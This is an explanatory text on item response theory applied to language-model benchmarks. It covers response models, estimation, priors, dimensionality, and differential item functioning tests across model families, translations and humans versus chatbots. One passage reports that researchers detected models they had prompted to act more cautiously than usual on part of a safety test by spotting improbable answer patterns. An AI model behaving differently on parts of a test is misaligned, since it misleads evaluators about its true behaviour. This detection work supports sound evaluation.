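In the Rasch model, a language model with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts log-odds into a probability. It is also called the one-parameter model because each item has only one parameter, its difficulty. A language model with θ = 1 has a 0.73 chance of success on an item with b = 0 and a 0.27 chance on one with b = 2.

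The two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Discrimination (a) is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability near θ = b. An item with high discrimination separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. When a is near zero, weak and strong models do about equally well on the item.

The three-parameter model also allows for guessing:

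P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

Here c is the success rate of a model with very low ability, which should be about 0.25 on a question with four options. When c is above zero, a model with θ = b succeeds more than half the time (62.5% for c = 0.25).

The table gives the chance of success for a model with θ = 1 under different values of a and c.

| Formula | Item with b = 0 | Item with b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
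| One-parameter | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Two-parameter, a = 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Two-parameter, a = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Three-parameter, a = 1, c = 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

In the one-parameter model, a language model's estimated ability θ depends only on how many items it answers correctly. The two-parameter model weights each answer by the item's discrimination a. *Position* (2025) points out that two language models with the same accuracy can therefore receive different abilities if their errors fall on items with different discriminations. For example, suppose two items have difficulty b = 0, but one has a = 2 and the other has a = 0.5. A language model that solves only the first item has an estimated θ of about 0.86, and one that solves only the second has an estimated θ of about −0.86.

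The two-parameter model seems a sensible default for most purposes. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted response models to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe or truthful answer as a success. Discrimination varied about tenfold across the items within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the one-parameter model on all eight. On a standard measure that weighs fit against complexity, adding a guessing parameter helped for only one benchmark, and on a stricter measure the best model never had more than two parameters.

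Most of those benchmarks score free-text responses, so guessing hardly matters. It matters more when a dataset mixes formats. In the table, guessing raises the chance of success on the item with b = 2 from 0.27 to 0.45. A one-parameter fit would estimate that item's difficulty at about 1.2, so a four-option question would look considerably easier than an equally demanding open-ended one. If the phenomenon items are open-ended and the controls are multiple-choice, matching on estimated difficulty would pair the phenomenon items with more demanding controls. Estimating c from the data takes many weak models, so a simpler solution is to set it to one over the number of options, as Land and Bikel did in the first stage of their fit.

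#### Wrong answer keys

An item with a wrong answer key looks very hard, because strong models keep "failing" it. Land and Bikel look for such items with a fourth parameter, d, the success rate of a model with unlimited ability:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

On a sound item, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d = 1 and once with d = 0 and compared the two fits. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models agree with the key less often than weaker ones do. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding questions with no clear best answer, 95% had a wrong key. Language models supplied the reference judgements, so this figure may be somewhat off. The check needs only the response matrix and seems especially useful before training a probe to detect errors, since a wrong key causes correct answers to be labelled as errors.

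### Fixing the scale

The answers determine only the differences between abilities and difficulties. If a model has θ = 1 and an item has b = 0, adding 5 to every θ and every b gives θ = 6 and b = 5, but the difference is still 1 and the chance of success is still 0.73. In the two-parameter model, doubling every θ and b while halving every a also leaves every probability unchanged. Such solutions fit any data equally well, so the researcher has to fix the zero and the unit by convention.

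Land and Bikel, like many others, set the mean of the abilities in the pool to 0 and their standard deviation to 1. Guessing aside, the average model in the pool then has an even chance of solving an item with b = 0. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, explains that this zero is as arbitrary as that of the Celsius scale. Differences in difficulty are meaningful, but it makes no sense to call an item with b = 2 twice as hard as one with b = 1.

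In datasets assembled from existing benchmarks, item difficulties may not be comparable if they were estimated from different models. Suppose the control items' difficulties were estimated from old models and the phenomenon items' from recent ones, with the average ability of each group of models set to 0 by convention. If the recent models are 1.5 units better on average, a phenomenon item with b = 0 is 1.5 units harder than a control item with b = 0. Matching items on the published values would then create the imbalance that the researcher wanted to remove. The safest solution is to have the same models answer both halves of the dataset and fit one item response model to all their answers.

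Predicted probabilities avoid some of these difficulties because they don't depend on the convention. A researcher who has estimated the studied model's θ on the same scale can match items on the model's predicted chance of answering them correctly. This also accounts for discrimination, which matching on b alone ignores.

### Estimating abilities and difficulties

The most direct method, joint maximum likelihood, looks for the abilities and item parameters that make the observed answers most probable. Takayama and Shimizu hold the item parameters fixed and update the abilities, then hold the abilities fixed and update the item parameters, rescale, and repeat until the values settle. The values may settle on a solution that is not the best one. Paquin and Jain avoid this method because of a more serious problem. Each additional model adds another unknown ability θ, so with a fixed set of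 items, the item estimates need not converge to the true values however many models there are.

Marginal maximum likelihood avoids this by averaging over a distribution of abilities, usually normal, instead of estimating each ability along with the items. Bayesian methods combine a prior distribution for every parameter with the answers. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a large sample of plausible parameter values, which is thorough but slow. Variational inference is faster because it approximates the resulting distribution with a simpler one. Some recent studies use neural networks instead.

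In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural estimator. They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated answers under three response models, in 18,000 conditions. The classical estimators were sometimes infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable estimators could give unreliable item estimates and model rankings when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed.

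The second problem is probably more serious for interpretability. A dataset of a few hundred items is small enough for the slower methods, but the pool of models may also be small, and if it mixes tiny open models with large commercial ones, their abilities can easily form two clusters instead of a bell curve.

The neural estimator in *Lost in Benchmarks?* performed well overall, but its item estimates remain in doubt. It predicted held-out answers with 80% accuracy, compared with 71% to 72% for four conventional methods, and it ranked the models consistently. However, Zhou, Huang and colleagues estimated four parameters for each of 41,871 items from the answers of only 12 models. When they refitted the estimator on random subsets of the items, the new difficulties correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with the originals. The same 12 models supplied the answers each time, so this test can't show whether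 12 other models would have produced similar difficulties.

#### Keeping extreme estimates in check

An item can have an infinite estimate even when some models fail it. If every model above a certain ability solves the item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination a grows without limit. When the pool of models is small, many items show this pattern by chance. Conventional software can also fail to return any estimates. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* reports that the package mirt returned no result in tests with 2,000 or 5,000 items. This can happen when the answers to an item barely vary or when two items have nearly identical patterns of answers.

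Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dealt with extreme values by adding priors that pull discriminations and item intercepts towards moderate ones. To see whether this helped, they split the language models at random into two halves and fitted the item response model to each half separately. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other, averaging over ten splits. The items came from two benchmarks of harmful requests.

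| Benchmark | Discrimination retained without priors | Discrimination retained with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, most of the top items' apparent discrimination was noise in one half of the pool. The improvement in retention with priors overstates the gain in accuracy, because priors pull the estimates from both halves towards the same values. A prior strong enough to override the data would give every item the same discrimination and a retention of 100%. Still, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that most item estimates hardly changed, so the priors seem to have acted mainly on the extreme ones. An interpretability team with one or two hundred models should probably use priors. The same split-half test on difficulty (b) would be worth adding, since that is the parameter the team needs.

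### When a domain needs its own ability

A single θ assumes that a model's strengths and weaknesses are the same in every domain, apart from its deviations on particular items. A multidimensional model gives each respondent several abilities. With two, the formula is

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)

where θ₁ might be ability in mathematics, θ₂ ability in law, and a₁ and a₂ how much the item depends on each. If a₂ is zero, only mathematics matters. When both are above zero, the abilities can compensate for each other. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of recognising a person by face or by voice, where strength in one makes up for weakness in the other. The formula suits a word problem less well, since a model that misreads the question gains little from being good at algebra.

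#### What multidimensional fits have found

An early attempt to find differences between datasets in this way failed. In *Clustering Examples in Multi-Dataset NLP Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Rodriguez, Htut and colleagues (2022) fitted a five-dimensional model to 24,620 sentiment items from five datasets. They expected items from the same dataset to have similar difficulties across the dimensions. Instead, the items clustered by correct answer, such as "positive" or "neutral", and formed no distinct clusters by dataset.

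The pool of models explains much of this result. It had only seven models, which allow at most 128 patterns of right and wrong answers for all those items. One of the seven was a baseline that always answered "positive", so its row in the response matrix marked exactly which items had that label. The fit was therefore almost certain to reflect the difference between labels. The study is a good warning about small pools and respondents with a fixed answer, but it does not show that item response models cannot distinguish between datasets.

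*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), fitted an item response model to 100 language models' answers to over 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The fit used no information about what each benchmark was for. It produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as general reasoning and safety. The same two appeared when the team repeated the analysis.

Scores on BBQ, a benchmark designed to measure social bias, correlated at 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and at −0.06 with the safety dimension. A probe that separates a model's biased answers on BBQ from its unbiased ones might therefore be tracking failures of reasoning.

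Ai2 also reports that BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, versus 70% for a method that used only each model's average score on the benchmark. That method ignored the difficulty of individual questions, which a one-dimensional model would take into account, so the comparison doesn't show that two dimensions are better than one. Ai2 acknowledges that the dimensions also depend on the mix of benchmarks. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

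#### Deciding how many abilities to use

One way to choose the number of dimensions, or abilities, is to check whether adding more improves the prediction of answers held out from the fit. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) compared models with 2, 3, 5, 10 and 15 dimensions in this way and settled on five, partly to keep the result interpretable. Hofmann and colleagues got better results from a separate one-dimensional model for each of their six benchmarks than from multidimensional models or a single ability shared across all six.

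It also matters how much the abilities differ. Paquin and Jain gave each model two abilities on MMLU, one for science, technology, engineering and mathematics and one for all other subjects. This predicted held-out answers better than a single ability, but the two abilities correlated at 0.965. At that correlation, a typical model's standing in the two areas differs by about a quarter of a standard deviation. For an item with a discrimination of 1, that difference changes a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 57%.

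That is small enough to ignore in many studies, but it describes the pool, not the model under study. A model trained for mathematics, such as the Qwen2.5-Math models that appear in several studies of difficulty, could deviate much more from the pattern. It makes sense to estimate the studied model's ability separately in each domain and use a single ability estimate only if the separate ones are close.

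Exploratory fits are also ambiguous because rotating the axes of a multidimensional model, or reversing one of them, can leave every prediction the same. For example, most of the jailbreak benchmarks correlate at around −0.9 with BenchMIRT's safety dimension, so a low value means a safer model. In most interpretability datasets, researchers know each item's domain, so they can fix in advance which items depend on which ability, as Paquin and Jain did.

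Separate abilities also bring back the problem of the arbitrary zero. If one ability governs algebra items and another governs law items, each scale has its own zero, usually the pool's average. An algebra item and a law item with the same b are then equally hard for the average model in the pool, but not necessarily for other respondents. If all the phenomenon items are about algebra and all the controls are about law, the researcher cannot use any item response model to determine which set is harder independently of the choice of respondents. The researcher can still compare the studied model's predicted chances of success in the two domains.

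### Checking the fit

A response model produces estimates even when it describes the data poorly. The most useful check is to hide some of the answers, fit the model to the rest and predict the hidden ones. Of the hidden answers given about a 70% chance of being correct, roughly 70% should be correct. In an interpretability dataset, this should hold separately for the phenomenon items and the controls, because a good average can hide a poor fit in one group. Land and Bikel ran a check on held-out answers and found that most of the misfit was in subsets with many wrong answer keys.

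Item response models also assume that a language model's answers to different items are independent, given its ability. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends testing this by looking for correlations in the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted answers. Items about the same passage or from the same template often have correlated residuals, since a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Interpretability datasets are especially likely to break this assumption because they often contain several versions of the same question. Ten rewordings of one question provide less information about ability than ten unrelated questions, so a fit that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty in θ.

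Factor analysis identifies groups of correlated items. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, it can show whether a benchmark measures one intended capability or also reflects formatting, an imbalance among the correct answers, or training data contamination.

Under the one- and two-parameter models, if one language model has a higher chance of success than another on some item, it must have a higher chance on every item. Researchers can check this by having the language models attempt each item repeatedly, estimating their chances of success, and looking for reversals. This check is rarely possible with people, who usually see each question only once. BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma are an extreme case. They favoured opposite answers to the same yes-or-no questions, so a single ability for each could not describe their results. Small reversals can arise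 by luck, so the test needs many attempts per item.

An item response model can fit well overall even when some items behave differently for different groups of models. Individual models can also give improbable patterns of answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used such patterns to detect models that they had prompted to act more cautiously than usual on part of a safety test.

#### Items with almost no discrimination

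Estimates of difficulty (b) become meaningless as discrimination (a) approaches zero. Suppose a model of average ability (θ = 0) has a 45% chance of solving an item, which is log-odds of −0.2. Then b is 0.2 if a = 1, 4 if a = 0.05, and nearly 7 if a = 0.03. A tiny error in estimating a can therefore change the item's rating from hard to seemingly impossible, even though every model in the pool has close to a 45% chance of solving it.

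Such items are common in some subjects. Takayama and Shimizu fitted a separate model to each MMLU subject, using data derived mostly from probabilities. In high school mathematics, 121 of 270 items had an estimated discrimination of zero, compared with 5 of 193 in high school government and politics. If a researcher took phenomenon items from mathematics and controls from politics, the difficulty estimates would be far less trustworthy for the phenomenon items than for the controls. Predicted success rates are steadier than difficulty estimates for low-discrimination items, and reporting the discriminations for each label would let readers see the problem.

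### Carrying the uncertainty forward

Researchers who use b as a control usually treat the estimate as the true difficulty. If true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 and the estimates have a standard error of 0.5, the estimates account for only about 80% of the variance in true difficulty. After a linear adjustment for the estimates, the remaining 20% can still help a probe separate the labels. Adding items to the interpretability dataset won't remove this confounding, because the error in each item's estimate shrinks only with more respondents.

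The estimate of the studied model's ability also has error. Takayama and Shimizu held the item parameters fixed when they compared ability estimates for the 22 models with both kinds of response, and they note that their standard errors therefore leave out uncertainty in the item parameters. An interpretability study that estimates θ this way would leave it out too.

Resampling can account for both kinds of uncertainty in the final result. The researcher draws a new pool of model families at random, with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. They then refit the response model, re-estimate the studied model's ability, match the items again and recalculate the probe's AUROC. Repeating this a few hundred times gives a range of results. The researcher draws whole families instead of single models to keep related models together. With 100 models from only eight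 families, the range will probably be wide.

Resampling shows how much the result depends on the pool, but it does not remove the leftover confounding. Refitting the response model with half of the families can help detect that confounding, because it makes the difficulty estimates noisier. If the probe's adjusted AUROC tends to rise when difficulty is controlled less well, difficulty probably accounts for part of the original value as well.

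## Testing whether items behave differently at equal ability

An item response model gives each item a single difficulty b that applies to every respondent. If an item is harder for one group of models than for another group of equal ability, the b estimated from the whole pool is wrong for at least one of the groups. Such an item shows differential item functioning (DIF), which Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, define as a difference between groups in how respondents of equal ability answer an item.

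Two groups of models can have different success rates on an item without DIF if the groups differ in ability. Suppose weak models solve an item 40% of the time and strong models 80% of the time, regardless of developer. If 80 of developer A's 100 models are strong, but only 20 of developer B's 100, then A's models solve the item 72% of the time and B's 48%. The whole gap comes from ability, since the item works the same way for both developers' models. Test theorists call such a difference in ability between groups "impact".

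The size of the DIF can depend on ability. One common model writes the difference in log-odds of success between two groups of equal ability as

difference in log-odds = u + vθ

If v is zero, the difference is the same at every ability and the DIF is uniform; otherwise, it is non-uniform. For example, suppose an item has difficulty b = 0 in both groups, but its discrimination a is 2 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. At θ = 1, the first group succeeds 88% of the time and the second 62%. At θ = −1, the rates are 12% and 38%, so the item favours the first group among strong models and the second among weak ones. Non-uniform DIF can also grow or shrink with ability without changing direction.

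### What can serve as a group

A group can be a model family, a developer's models, the checkpoints from one stage of training, or a condition under which models answer. Wallin and Huang list language and "an experimentally defined condition" among the possible grouping variables, so 100 models that answer under an honest instruction and again under a deceptive one can count as two groups. The standard tests assume independent groups, but here both sets of answers come from the same models. Checkpoints from a single training run are not independent either.

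Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis compares groups of respondents on the same item, whereas most interpretability datasets are used to compare groups of items within one model. A DIF test therefore cannot show whether the phenomenon items are harder than the controls. Repeated attempts by a single model also cannot substitute for a group of respondents, because they show only how far that model deviates from the expected success rate.

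DIF analysis can still check the difficulty estimates that the comparison depends on. If the studied model's family finds an item harder than other families of equal ability do, the pool's value of b understates the item's difficulty for that model. If a translated or reformatted item shows DIF against the original, the two versions need separate difficulty estimates. (The same statistic can also compare how often a feature fires on phenomenon and control items, with items in place of respondents.)

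### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The Mantel-Haenszel test compares two groups' answers to an item at each level of ability, then combines the results. The researcher names one group the reference group and the other the focal group, estimates every respondent's ability, and sorts the respondents into levels. At each level, they count each group's right and wrong answers. The table shows these counts for one item at two ability levels.

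| Ability level | Reference: right | Reference: wrong | Focal: right | Focal: wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40 | 60 | 25 | 75 | 2 |
| Higher | 80 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 2 |

At the lower level, the odds of a right answer are 40/60 in the reference group and 25/75 in the focal group, which gives an odds ratio of 2. At the higher level they are 80/20 and 60/30, which again gives 2. The common odds ratio combines the levels:

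α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

At each level, A and B are the reference group's numbers of right and wrong answers, C and D are the focal group's, and N is the total. The numerator is 40 × 75 / 200 + 80 × 30 / 190, or 27.6, and the denominator is 60 × 25 / 200 + 20 × 60 / 190, or 13.8. The common odds ratio α is therefore 2. A value of 1 would mean no uniform DIF.

The testing industry usually converts α to the delta scale by multiplying ln(α) by −2.35. The item scores −1.63, and the minus sign means it favours the reference group. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, give the usual categories, which are based on the score's absolute value. DIF is negligible if this value is below 1 or the score is not significantly different from zero, large if the value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1, and moderate otherwise.

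The standard error for this item is about 0.53. The score is three standard errors from zero but only 1.2 standard errors beyond 1, so the item has moderate DIF, not large. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler cut-off and classifies DIF as large whenever the odds ratio is at least 2 in either direction, which would include this item. It is safer to report the odds ratio and its standard error than the category alone.

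The example has 390 respondents. With 39 in the same proportions, the standard error would be about 1.7, and the same odds ratio would be indistinguishable from 1. Maeda and Lu say each item needs hundreds, if not thousands, of respondents per group, and few model families contain that many distinct models.

A small pool also forces the researcher to use wide ability levels. If one group is stronger overall, its members will tend to be stronger within a wide level too, and this leftover difference in ability can look like DIF.

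### The logistic regression test

The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss non-uniform DIF completely. In the example with discriminations of 2 and 0.5, equal numbers of models at θ = −1 and θ = 1 would give a common odds ratio of exactly 1, because the two opposite differences cancel out. Logistic regression avoids this by letting the difference vary with ability:

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

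S is the respondent's ability score, and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The researcher fits the equation first with ability alone, then with the group term β₂ added, and finally with the interaction term β₃ added as well. If the second fit is significantly better than the first, the item shows evidence of uniform DIF. If the third is significantly better than the second, the DIF is non-uniform.

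For the worked item, setting S to 0 at the lower level and 1 at the higher level gives β₂ = −0.69 and β₃ = 0. The focal group's odds of success are therefore half the reference group's at both levels, which matches the Mantel-Haenszel result.

### Why the tests need anchor items

Both tests need an ability score that does not depend on items with DIF. Anchors are items that a researcher assumes work the same way in all groups and uses to put the groups on one scale. Without anchors, the researcher cannot distinguish a change that affects every item equally from a change in ability. In the Rasch model, an instruction that makes every item harder by 1 has the same effect on the answers as one that lowers every model's ability by 1, so the instruction produces no detectable DIF.

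Wallin and Huang illustrate the consequences with five items. On the true scale, three items work the same way in both groups, and the other two are easier for the focal group by 0.6 and 0.8. The bottom row of the table shows the result when a researcher wrongly picks the fifth item as the anchor.

| Assumption | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Focal group's ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
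| True scale | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Item 5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

The two rows predict identical answers, so no amount of data could show that the second is wrong. In the second row, the three sound items appear to have DIF and the faulty one appears to have none.

One solution is to assume that most items are sound. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) does this with a penalty that favours solutions in which many items have no DIF. In the five-item example, choosing the scale that minimises the sum of the absolute DIF effects sets the median effect to zero and recovers the true row. But if three of the five items had become easier by 0.8, the same rule would treat those three as sound and flag the two that had not changed.

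Purification is an older solution. The researcher first measures ability with all the items, tests each item for DIF, and removes the flagged ones from the ability score. The researcher then recalculates ability and retests all the items, repeating until the set of flagged items stops changing. Purification works only if the remaining items are free of DIF. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) adds that the result of stepwise selection can depend on the items it starts with. Later significance tests may also produce more false positives than their stated level, because they ignore the uncertainty in the selection.

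A researcher can answer some interpretability questions without anchors. In the Rasch model, moving the zero changes every item's DIF by the same amount, so the difference between two items stays the same. In the table, items 1 and 4 differ by 0.6 in both rows. Suppose a deceptive instruction makes the phenomenon items 0.9 harder and the controls 0.2 harder on average. The difference of 0.7 does not depend on where the zero lies, so the researcher knows that the instruction made the phenomenon items harder relative to the controls. The researcher needs an anchor only to determine which half of the dataset changed.

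### Are the most stable items a circular choice?

Researchers without trusted anchors often use the items that vary least in their own data as anchors, then test the rest. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* does this with translated benchmarks and the answers of about 100 language models. It takes the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages as anchors and tests the others for DIF relative to English.

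| Benchmark | Tested items with significant DIF | Range across languages | Average shift in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 48.3% | 34% to 63% | 1.14 |
| Global MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 31.8% | 21% to 69% | 1.50 |

The choice of anchors is partly circular because it removes the items that looked most stable and leaves those that looked least stable, partly by chance. However, this can account for only a small part of the result. On MGSM, 63 of the 250 items were anchors, and 48.3% of the other 187, or about 90 items, showed DIF. Even if no anchor had DIF, the true rate across all 250 items would be about 36%, three quarters of the reported rate. The same calculation gives roughly 24% for Global MMLU.

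Sampling error does not explain the MGSM result either. With about 100 models, the error in the difference between two difficulty estimates is around 0.3 for an item of average difficulty, far less than the average shift of 1.14. The Global MMLU shifts are harder to interpret because they are larger on average but less often significant, which suggests noisier estimates.

A more serious problem is that an item can keep its rank even when its difficulty changes. If translation into Swahili made most items harder by the same amount, they would stay in the same order relative to each other, and the researchers would probably choose many of them as anchors. Very easy and very hard items also tend to keep their ranks because few items lie beyond them, but their difficulty estimates are the least precise.

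The paper concludes that the instability comes from particular items, not from the language as a whole. The test does show that particular items are unstable, so a difficulty score estimated in English is unsafe to use for a translated dataset. But it cannot rule out an effect of the whole language, because the anchors remove any shift common to the whole language before the test begins.

Choosing the anchors with one set of models and testing items with another would remove the circularity that comes from chance. But this would not reveal a shift common to most items, because the same shift would appear in both sets of models.

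### Model families in five benchmarks

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) compared five model families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral/Mixtral and Phi). For each of five benchmarks, they used answers from between 1,823 and 5,000 models. They divided the accounts that uploaded the models into two halves, so no account's models appeared in both.

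Using half of the models, they estimated each model's ability without the family labels, then measured how far each family's success rate on each item differed from the expected rate. An item's DIF score was the gap between its most favoured and least favoured family. They ran three rounds of purification and kept the half of the items with the least DIF, preserving the benchmark's mix of subjects and difficulty. They scored the other half of the models on these items, then swapped the two groups of models and repeated the process.

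Zheng and Yang mainly measured how often two models from different families switched order, among pairs that scored within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark. Dropping half of any benchmark will reverse some close pairs, so they also scored the models on 1,000 random selections of items with the same size and mix. The last column of the table shows how well the DIF itself replicates. It gives the share of items in the top fifth by DIF in one half of the accounts that were also in the top fifth in the other half, which would be 20% by chance.

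| Benchmark | Reversals, low-DIF items | Reversals, random items | Overlap of high-DIF items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% | 31.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% | 36.1% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% | 38.5% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% | 37.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% | 38.5% |

On four benchmarks, removing the high-DIF items reversed many more close pairs than removing random items did. On WinoGrande, a set of 1,267 questions about what a word refers to, it did not reverse significantly more (p = 0.689). WinoGrande may still have DIF, since its overlap is as high as that of any other benchmark. Removing random items already reversed about a third of its close pairs, so their order was unstable to begin with. When Zheng and Yang left out the Mistral/Mixtral models, the excess over random removal was significant, at 6.4 points.

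On the other benchmarks, close pairs from the same family also reversed about ten percentage points more often on the low-DIF items than on random ones, so differences between families explain only part of the effect. Pairs from different families showed an additional effect of 6.7 to 18.0 points. The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers adjusted for ability. With a different estimator, the excess on MMLU fell from 24.4 to 9.2 points but remained significant.

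For an interpretability team, the replication matters more than the reversals because it suggests that models in a family share part of their deviation from general difficulty. Difficulty estimates from a pool made up mainly of other families will therefore be wrong in a predictable direction for some items. But an overlap of 31% to 39% is modest, so a list of high-DIF items from one set of models would be a poor guide to exactly which items to exclude for another.

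### Humans and chatbots

Zeinfeld and colleagues treated humans as the reference group and chatbots as the focal group. They used a school chemistry test with 22 items and the 40 quantitative items of a university entrance exam. Each of six chatbots took each test 20 times, and the researchers counted every attempt as a separate respondent, giving 120 per test. They ran both DIF tests, using each respondent's score on the other items as the measure of ability.

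The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 46 of the 62 items and logistic regression flagged 20. Logistic regression required a minimum improvement in fit as well as significance, which helps explain the smaller number. All 20 were also among the 46, but the two tests gave opposite directions for every one.

The Mantel-Haenszel labels are most likely reversed. On the last chemistry item, 66% of students and 24% of chatbots answered correctly, yet the Mantel-Haenszel results list it as an advantage for chatbots. Chatbots averaged 76% on the test and students 71%, so adjusting for ability could not turn that deficit into an advantage. The logistic regression results fit the raw scores.

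Zeinfeld and colleagues instead responded to the disagreement by checking for false positives. They replaced the chatbots with random samples of 60 humans, repeated this 50 times, and counted how often each test flagged an item. They concluded that the Mantel-Haenszel test was noisy and recommended logistic regression, but their counts give little support for this. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged about 3% of items per run on the entrance exam and 2.5% on the chemistry test, both below its 5% significance level. Logistic regression flagged none on the entrance exam but about 3% on the chemistry test, mostly the same three items, which barely distinguished strong students from weak ones.

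The check also leaves out the main source of false positives, the dependence between runs of the same chatbot. Twenty runs of one chatbot are not independent respondents the way sixty different people are, so the focal group effectively has six respondents, from three developers. The results show where those six chatbots differed from students, but the significance tests provide little evidence about chatbots in general. A better check would keep each chatbot's 20 runs together, for example by comparing one developer's chatbots with another's.

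### What a flag means

A significant DIF result means that group membership predicts the answer after matching on ability, but it does not identify the cause. Suppose a geometry problem in a mathematics dataset is unusually hard for one model family. The problem's layout might cause those models to make errors, which would make it a nuisance factor that should be removed. The family might be weak at spatial reasoning, a second ability that a single θ does not capture. Or the dataset's creators might have included geometry on purpose as part of mathematics, in which case removing the item would change what the dataset measures.

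Ackerman and Ma (2025), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, explain most DIF by a second ability. On this account, DIF arises only when the item draws on the second ability and the groups differ in that ability even when they are equal in the first. In their simulation, DIF appeared when they matched respondents on either ability alone or on the total score, and disappeared when they matched on both abilities.

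Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found a similar pattern in HarmBench, where a safe model should refuse every request. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. When they matched the models on one overall refusal score, a handful of items showed DIF. When they instead used separate scores for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text, most of those items no longer showed DIF. A response model with these three abilities also predicted held-out answers better than any response model with one ability.

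A DIF flag can disappear even if the developers' models behave differently. Suppose one developer trains its models to be stricter about copyright. The copyright items would show DIF when models are compared on a single refusal score, but not on a separate copyright score, where the strictness would count as higher ability. This is the shared-shift problem within one domain. Stewart and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out such differences, and with only 32 models they could also have missed moderate DIF.

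Adjusting for more abilities does not settle whether items behave differently across families at equal ability. Zheng and Yang allowed for 8 to 128 dimensions of ability, depending on the benchmark, and still found family effects that replicated. Half of their fits predicted best with the largest number of dimensions allowed, so further abilities may remain. A very flexible adjustment could also absorb real differences between families and hide DIF.

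Besides a second ability, a difference in how groups solve items can cause DIF. Ackerman and Ma also simulated two groups with identical abilities that solved four of the 30 items differently. On those items, only one group could make up for weakness in one skill with strength in another. The tests flagged three of the four items in 65% to 85% of runs, and the fourth had low discrimination. Ackerman and Ma note that matching on both abilities does not remove this kind of DIF. In an interpretability study, the researcher may be looking for such a difference in strategy. If an instruction to reason in writing changes which items are hard, the DIF is a result of the phenomenon and not a fault in the items.

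Maeda and Lu provide evidence that many DIF flags reflect intended content. They trained a language model to predict DIF from the wording of more than 42,000 school test items. Many of the words that drove its predictions belonged to minor subjects that the test's designers had deliberately included. This is a good argument against deleting flagged items automatically, but it covers only part of the DIF, since the predictions accounted for 4% to 32% of its variation, depending on the groups compared.

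#### Separating the causes

In *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, Suk and Lyu (2026) argue that ordinary DIF is only an association and try to identify its cause. One of their examples is an algebra problem that requires pupils to know how many wheels a bicycle and a tricycle have. They split being an English learner into vocabulary, which affects the answer directly but has nothing to do with algebra, and understanding lessons taught in English, which affects algebra ability. They define the unfair effect as how much the chance of success at a given ability would change if only the vocabulary component changed.

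This definition is clearer than asking what would happen if a pupil belonged to another group. But Suk and Lyu assume that both components coincide exactly with English-learner status, so no pupil in the observed data has one without the other, and we cannot tell from the data which is responsible. In the simpler case, where the groups do not differ in ability, their estimate is the ordinary difference between groups at equal ability, adjusted for measured confounders, and interpreting it causally depends on the assumptions.

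Suk and Lyu applied the new method to data from 2,200 American adults, and it flagged two wordy arithmetic problems (p = 0.003 and 0.012). The two standard tests also flagged both. Suk and Lyu attribute the effect to vocabulary, but people with smaller vocabularies may also read more slowly or have less practice with word problems, and adjusting for income and education would not fully remove such differences.

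Expert judgement has not been a reliable substitute. Ackerman and Ma report that test editors found it very difficult to explain why particular items had been flagged. Zheng and Yang had two language models label 250 high-DIF items and 250 matched controls without telling them which were which. None of ten types of content was reliably more or less common among the high-DIF items. The chemistry experts in the chatbot study found explanations, such as the chatbots' difficulty with diagrams, but they knew beforehand which group each item favoured and did not look at unflagged items. Their explanations may be right, but given the results of the blind tests, they are probably best treated as hypotheses.

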